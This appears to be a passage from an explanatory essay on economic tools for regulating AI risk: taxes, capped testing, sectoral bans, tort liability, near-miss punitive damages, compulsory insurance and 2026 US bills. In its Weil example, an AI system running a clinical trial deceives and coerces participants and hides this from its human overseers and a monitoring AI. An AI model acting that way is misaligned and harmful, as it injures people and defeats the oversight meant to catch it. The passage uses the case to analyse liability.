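A developer may have no secret evidence and simply be more optimistic than society about the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a single developer whose belief about the risk is hidden and differs from society's. The developer has a finished algorithm and two periods in which to sell it, and harm to others grows with the number of users. In the first period, the developer can release the algorithm to everyone or try it on a limited group. A larger group gives a better chance of learning how harmful the algorithm is. In the second period, the developer can release or withdraw it.

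A tax on realized harm works perfectly if everyone agrees about the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to owe little tax and releases too readily, and one that is certain it will cause no harm ignores the tax.

A tax on expected harm avoids that problem because it uses the regulator's estimate, but developers still disagree with the regulator about how much a test is worth. An optimistic developer thinks it more likely that the results will permit a profitable release. The correct tax on testing has to offset this difference, so it depends on the developer's belief. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic so that they pay less.

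A flat tax per user does damage only in the first period. In the second, the regulator can set the tax to zero if the algorithm is worth releasing, or take all the revenue if it isn't, and every developer complies. The size of the first-period test is harder to control. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a million potential users, that a test on 100,000 would certainly be informative, and that the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers. A regulator might want 4,000 testers, which gives a 20 percent chance of learning something. Under the model's formula, a developer whose estimate of the test's benefit-to-cost ratio is twice the regulator's wants 16,000. A tax heavy enough to bring this developer down to 4,000 would make less optimistic developers test on fewer than 4,000.

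A limit of 4,000 gives the right result for all of them, because each would otherwise choose a larger test. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose a two-stage rule for risky algorithms. The regulator first limits the test to the best size, then uses the results to approve a full release or order a withdrawal. This reaches the social optimum without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing of April 2026 as a recent case of limited release, in which the company restricted access to its Claude Mythos model while it gathered information about risks.

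They distinguish this failure of taxes from the one in Weitzman's model, where the regulator is unsure of firms' costs and a price does badly when marginal cost is flat. In their model, the tax fails because the regulator cannot see developers' beliefs about harm to others, not because of the slopes of marginal cost and benefit. Uncertainty about harm does not affect the choice between prices and quantities in Weitzman's formula, but it matters here because developers expect to pay for harm, may suffer some of it themselves, and can test for it.

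The limit works because no developer in the model is more pessimistic than the regulator. A more pessimistic developer might test too little, and a maximum would not correct that. The model also measures welfare by the regulator's beliefs. If developers are optimistic because they know more, overruling them wastes their knowledge. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that taxes on realized harm perform well when developers are much better informed, disagreement is small and courts can enforce payment. The limit also works only if a small test is fairly safe. If a single user could cause a catastrophe, limiting the number of testers would give little protection. If release is irreversible, the two stages become a single decision to permit or forbid it.

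As with the quota, a sufficiently elaborate tax can imitate the rule. The appendix describes a tax that charges nothing if the developer chooses exactly the right number of users and otherwise takes at least all of the developer's revenue. Calling this a tax makes little practical difference, because the regulator still has to work out the right number first.

### Taxes and temporary bans by sector

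Both of those models concern one developer. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when a whole economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but might cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Society learns by waiting, because each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely. The best policy is therefore to adopt gradually, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest.

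In their illustration, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20 percent, and half of the sectors using the technology could not abandon it. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent. Faster progress favors slower adoption because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. But when the damage is smaller than the output the technology produces, faster progress favors earlier adoption.

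Firms adopt too soon because they bear only part of the damage. A yearly tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector:

tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q/(ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Q is the technology's quality, and (δ − γ)Q is the yearly damage that would fall on others. Dividing that damage by ρ − g, the discount rate minus the technology's growth rate, gives its discounted total over all later years.

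The formula is very sensitive to growth. In a sector where the damage to others would be twice its output, the values from the illustration give a first-year tax of 71 percent of output if the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and 500 percent if it grows by 3.8 percent. A regulator who knows the sector's damages exactly could still set a tax several times too high or too low by misjudging growth.

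A uniform tax across sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Firms with the least to lose still adopt first, and they may be the ones that endanger others most. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be profitable for social media companies and disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax can reach the optimum only if sectors with higher private damage also have higher social damage.

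If separate taxes are not feasible, the government can ban the technology in the most harmful sectors until the risk of disaster has fallen far enough. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such ban is always better than no regulation, and find that combining it with a uniform tax does better than either alone. This requires less information than separate taxes, but the government must still know which sectors are most dangerous.

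Their taxes work partly because of the assumption that firms and society agree on the probability of disaster, which Guerreiro and colleagues reject. The case for waiting also assumes that people will learn about the risks whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly through use, early adoption in a few sectors is valuable as an experiment. Good safeguards against misuse would also justify faster adoption.

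Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. Scaling up reveals dangers but cannot be undone, while waiting reveals some of them but delays the benefits. The rule with the best worst-case result is then a limit on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator revises as information arrives. A developer may go slower without penalty, and the regulator has no reason to object because it is less eager to advance than the developer. The same form of rule remains best if time also allows safety research to make a harmful technology safe. They do not say where the limits should be, and they consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight.

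## Can liability and insurance put a price on AI risk?

To set a tax or a cap, a government must estimate harm before it happens. Under liability law, courts decide how much the responsible firm must pay after the harm has happened, when they know more about it. A firm that expects to pay has a reason to be careful beforehand, so liability works as a price on risk.

Uncertainty about harm drops out of Weitzman's formula because firms ignore news about harm to others. Under liability, that news changes what firms expect to pay. In the earlier example with d = 1, uncertainty about harm caused a loss to society of 16.67 under both the tax and the cap. If firms had to pay for all harm and learned how high it was before choosing how much compute to use, they would choose the ideal amount, and that loss would disappear. The loss would remain if they learned this only after choosing.

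This result requires strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. American tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, mostly applies a weaker rule called negligence. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so liability gives a careful firm no reason to use less compute to reduce the harm that care does not prevent. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), courts do impose strict liability on a few "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, but they rarely add to the list.

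### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability suits AI better than a tax on risk does. Regulators can estimate the damage from one more ton of carbon, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. With AI, he expects it to be hard to estimate in advance how much risk a developer's decision adds, but easier to trace an actual harm to the system that caused it.

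No court could collect damages for a large enough catastrophe, because it would bankrupt the developer or even stop the legal system from working. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation, when a system does smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have been far worse. These damages would charge the developer for the risk of catastrophe.

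He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants and causes each of them $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. It divides that amount among the 100 participants as punitive damages, so each receives $20 million in addition to compensation.

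Punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation in this case. Courts have been reluctant to allow such high multiples, and they usually require proof of malice or recklessness, so Weil's proposal would need a change in the law. The award also depends heavily on a probability that is hard to estimate. A probability of 0.02 percent would lead to an award of $200 million, and 2 percent would lead to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. That gives the jury a real advantage over a regulator, who must decide before the failure, but one failed drug trial would still be weak evidence of the odds of a trillion-dollar disaster.

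The award covers the full risk only if a smaller accident always comes first. If only one in ten systems this dangerous ever causes a smaller harm that reaches court, a developer would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages for a risk that costs others $2 billion. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference. Weil accepts that his scheme works poorly if smaller accidents are unlikely.

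A developer could also avoid the entire $2 billion charge by fixing only the failures that lead to lawsuits, which would leave the 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe unchanged. Chen and Hua (2024), in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, studied a similar problem for products such as self-driving vehicles, which can cause ordinary accidents and may also carry an extreme risk too large for full liability. Making firms pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can discourage them from giving AI too much autonomy. If research reduces AI's risks in general, a well-designed liability rule leads to the right amounts of research and autonomy. If research can target the extreme risk separately, no liability rule is fully efficient. In the version published in *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulation limiting the extreme risk can then do better.

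Whether near-miss damages would work for AI therefore depends on whether the same safety work prevents both small and large failures. Making models more honest might prevent both. Safeguards that stop a model from helping terrorists build a bioweapon would probably prevent very few ordinary lawsuits.

### A leading or a supporting role

Weil was answering van der Merwe and colleagues, who think tort law should play an "important, albeit subsidiary" role. They value it because it covers new risks before anyone has written a rule for them, and because companies find it harder to lobby many courts than one agency. But victims must show what caused their injury, and someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved. Cases can take years, and most end in settlements that create no new law. Harms such as election interference seldom involve the kind of injury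 or property damage that courts compensate. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over liability if they had to pick one.

In reply, Weil argues that legislators could write strict liability and punitive damages into law now, without waiting for courts. Firms would respond as soon as they expected to pay. He also doubts that regulators could write adequate safety rules, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Rules can force companies to adopt known precautions, but a firm that must pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for new ones. He answers the worry that strict liability would hinder innovation by arguing that it discourages a project only when the risks exceed the benefits. If AI also benefits outsiders, he would subsidize those benefits directly.

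He concedes that liability cannot cover everything. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, and another company then neglects safety to stay ahead, no court would hold the publisher responsible for the other company's accident. American judgments also would not bind developers abroad without treaties to enforce them.

One of his opponents has since raised a more damaging objection. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the dangers of their own systems. Society relies on developers to find those dangers, so he considers liability on its own "in certain respects perverse" and wants regulators or neutral experts to check their work. Strict liability would somewhat weaken the incentive not to investigate or disclose, because victims would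 not need a company's internal documents to prove carelessness. Weil's punitive damages would strengthen it again, because a developer's own tests would often be the best evidence of how likely a catastrophe was.

### When liability does better than a tax

Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, gives Weil's position some formal support. His model has two competing versions of a technology, either of which may prove harmful, and people find out only by using it. The regulator can act against a version only after learning that it is harmful. Under these conditions, banning research gives the worst result of four policies, because firms keep using the harmful version that already exists. Banning use does better, a tax does at least as well as that ban, and liability does at least as well as the tax.

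The tax falls short because it leaves the other, less understood version untaxed. Suppose each version produces 20 of benefit in sectors it fits perfectly, and less elsewhere. The better understood version is sure to do 15 of harm for every 20 of benefit, while the less understood one has a one in three chance of doing the same. Gans's formulas imply that 20 percent of sectors use the better understood version if it alone is taxed. Under liability, users of the less understood version also expect to pay for possible harm, so 25 percent of sectors use the better understood one, which is the ideal share.

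Much of this advantage comes from limits on what the regulator can tax. Gans also proves that a tax on the expected harm of both versions would give the best outcome, given an assumption about how research effort turns into progress. Liability does better when, for political or practical reasons, the government can tax only proven harm.

His ranking also depends on the harm being moderate, large enough to outweigh the benefits of an early version of the technology but not those of an improved one. If the harm exceeded even the improved version's benefits, nobody should use the technology once the danger was clear, which Gans says strengthens the case for a ban. Gans also assumes that firms judge the risk correctly, but Guerreiro and colleagues showed that a developer that wrongly expects to do no harm ignores a charge for harm. And if people learn of a danger only through use, a catastrophe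 may be the first clear evidence of it.

### Firms that cannot pay

Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when its assets are too small to cover the harm it could cause, since it cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a firm has assets of $100 billion and faces Weil's 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe.

| Loss in a catastrophe | Expected harm | What the firm expects to pay | Share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
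| $50 billion | $100 million | $100 million | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $2 billion | $200 million | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $20 billion | $200 million | 1% |

A liable firm pays in full for the harm it causes until the damages use up its assets, and it pays nothing for any harm beyond that. Liability therefore gives the least protection where harm rises most steeply, which is also where a simple tax does badly under Weitzman's rule. In the running example with d = 1 and no errors, firms that paid a tenth of the harm would use 28.6 units of compute, close to the 30 they would use with no rule and well above the ideal of 20. Society would lose 110 compared with the ideal, against 150 with no rule.

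A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would hold frontier AI companies jointly liable for catastrophic damages beyond what one of them can afford, on the model of the state associations that step in when an insurer fails. Five companies worth $100 billion each could together pay half of a $1 trillion loss, and the industry's expected payment for one company's risk would rise from $200 million to $1 billion. The company taking the risk would still expect to pay only $200 million, while its rivals would expect to pay the other $800 million. The scheme would therefore reduce risk mainly if the rivals could find out what the company is doing and press it to stop.

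### What compulsory insurance adds

A law can also require developers to insure against the harm before they deploy a system. If it required cover for the full $1 trillion, an insurer that accepted the 0.2 percent estimate would charge at least $2 billion. The developer would have to pay that upfront, even if it was sure nothing would go wrong. Insurance therefore helps with overconfident developers as well as poor ones. If the insurer could observe safety measures and lowered the premium for them, the developer would also have a financial reason to take them.

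Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grew. A developer that could not find an affordable policy could deploy only if it raised enough money from investors to cover the risk itself. He calls this a hybrid of liability and regulation. In Weitzman's terms, the law acts as a price when an insurer offers affordable cover, but as a ban when every insurer refuses and the developer cannot raise the money.

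Insurers may refuse to cover an AI system, or charge too much, for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous it is. Suppose a system would bring $5 billion in benefits to its developer and the public, and carries $2 billion in expected harm. It would be worth deploying, but an insurer with no data might charge $6 billion to be safe, which is more than the benefits. Insurers could also charge too little, because they can go bankrupt. If the expected harm came from a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion loss, an insurer with $100 billion could charge as little as $200 million to cover it, since it would never pay more than it had. Regulators would have to check that insurers could pay, and the largest losses may be more than any private insurer could cover.

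The United States dealt with this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much nuclear companies must pay for an accident and requires them to insure up to that limit. The public bears most of the risk above it. Safety regulation addresses the risk of an accident itself. A limit makes insurance easier to sell and gives victims a reliable source of money, but it weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If a similar law limited AI liability to $10 billion, the developer in the example would expect to pay $20 million, or 1 percent of the expected harm.

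Weil rejects this approach for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but that no rules short of a global ban on the most capable models could guarantee the safety of AI. He therefore wants developers and their insurers to bear the extreme risks. This fits his aim of preventing catastrophes, but it does not establish who could pay for one.

Insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents and fear extremely high costs, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Some have tried to limit their exposure, although many existing policies for cyberattacks and general business liability cover some AI risks. AI companies that cannot buy enough insurance have considered setting aside investors' money instead, and Anthropic is reportedly paying part of a $1.5 billion legal settlement from its own funds. A $1.5 billion reserve would cover 0.15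 percent of a $1 trillion loss.

### The law in late 2026

American courts have begun to hear the first large group of tort suits over general-purpose AI models, including claims that chatbots contributed to users' suicides. Negligence is still the usual basis for such claims, but a model state bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would impose strict liability on frontier developers for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed how they trained their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to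 list training data* (2025).

The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with direct limits. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November 2026 and later a discussion draft. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). It would also let CAISI, the federal government's AI testing center, require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the inputs to AI development, which could include compute. One law could therefore create both a price set by courts and a cap required by regulators.

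Under the AI safety legislation outlined by Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, so states could adopt stricter rules. The power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would not take effect for 18 months.
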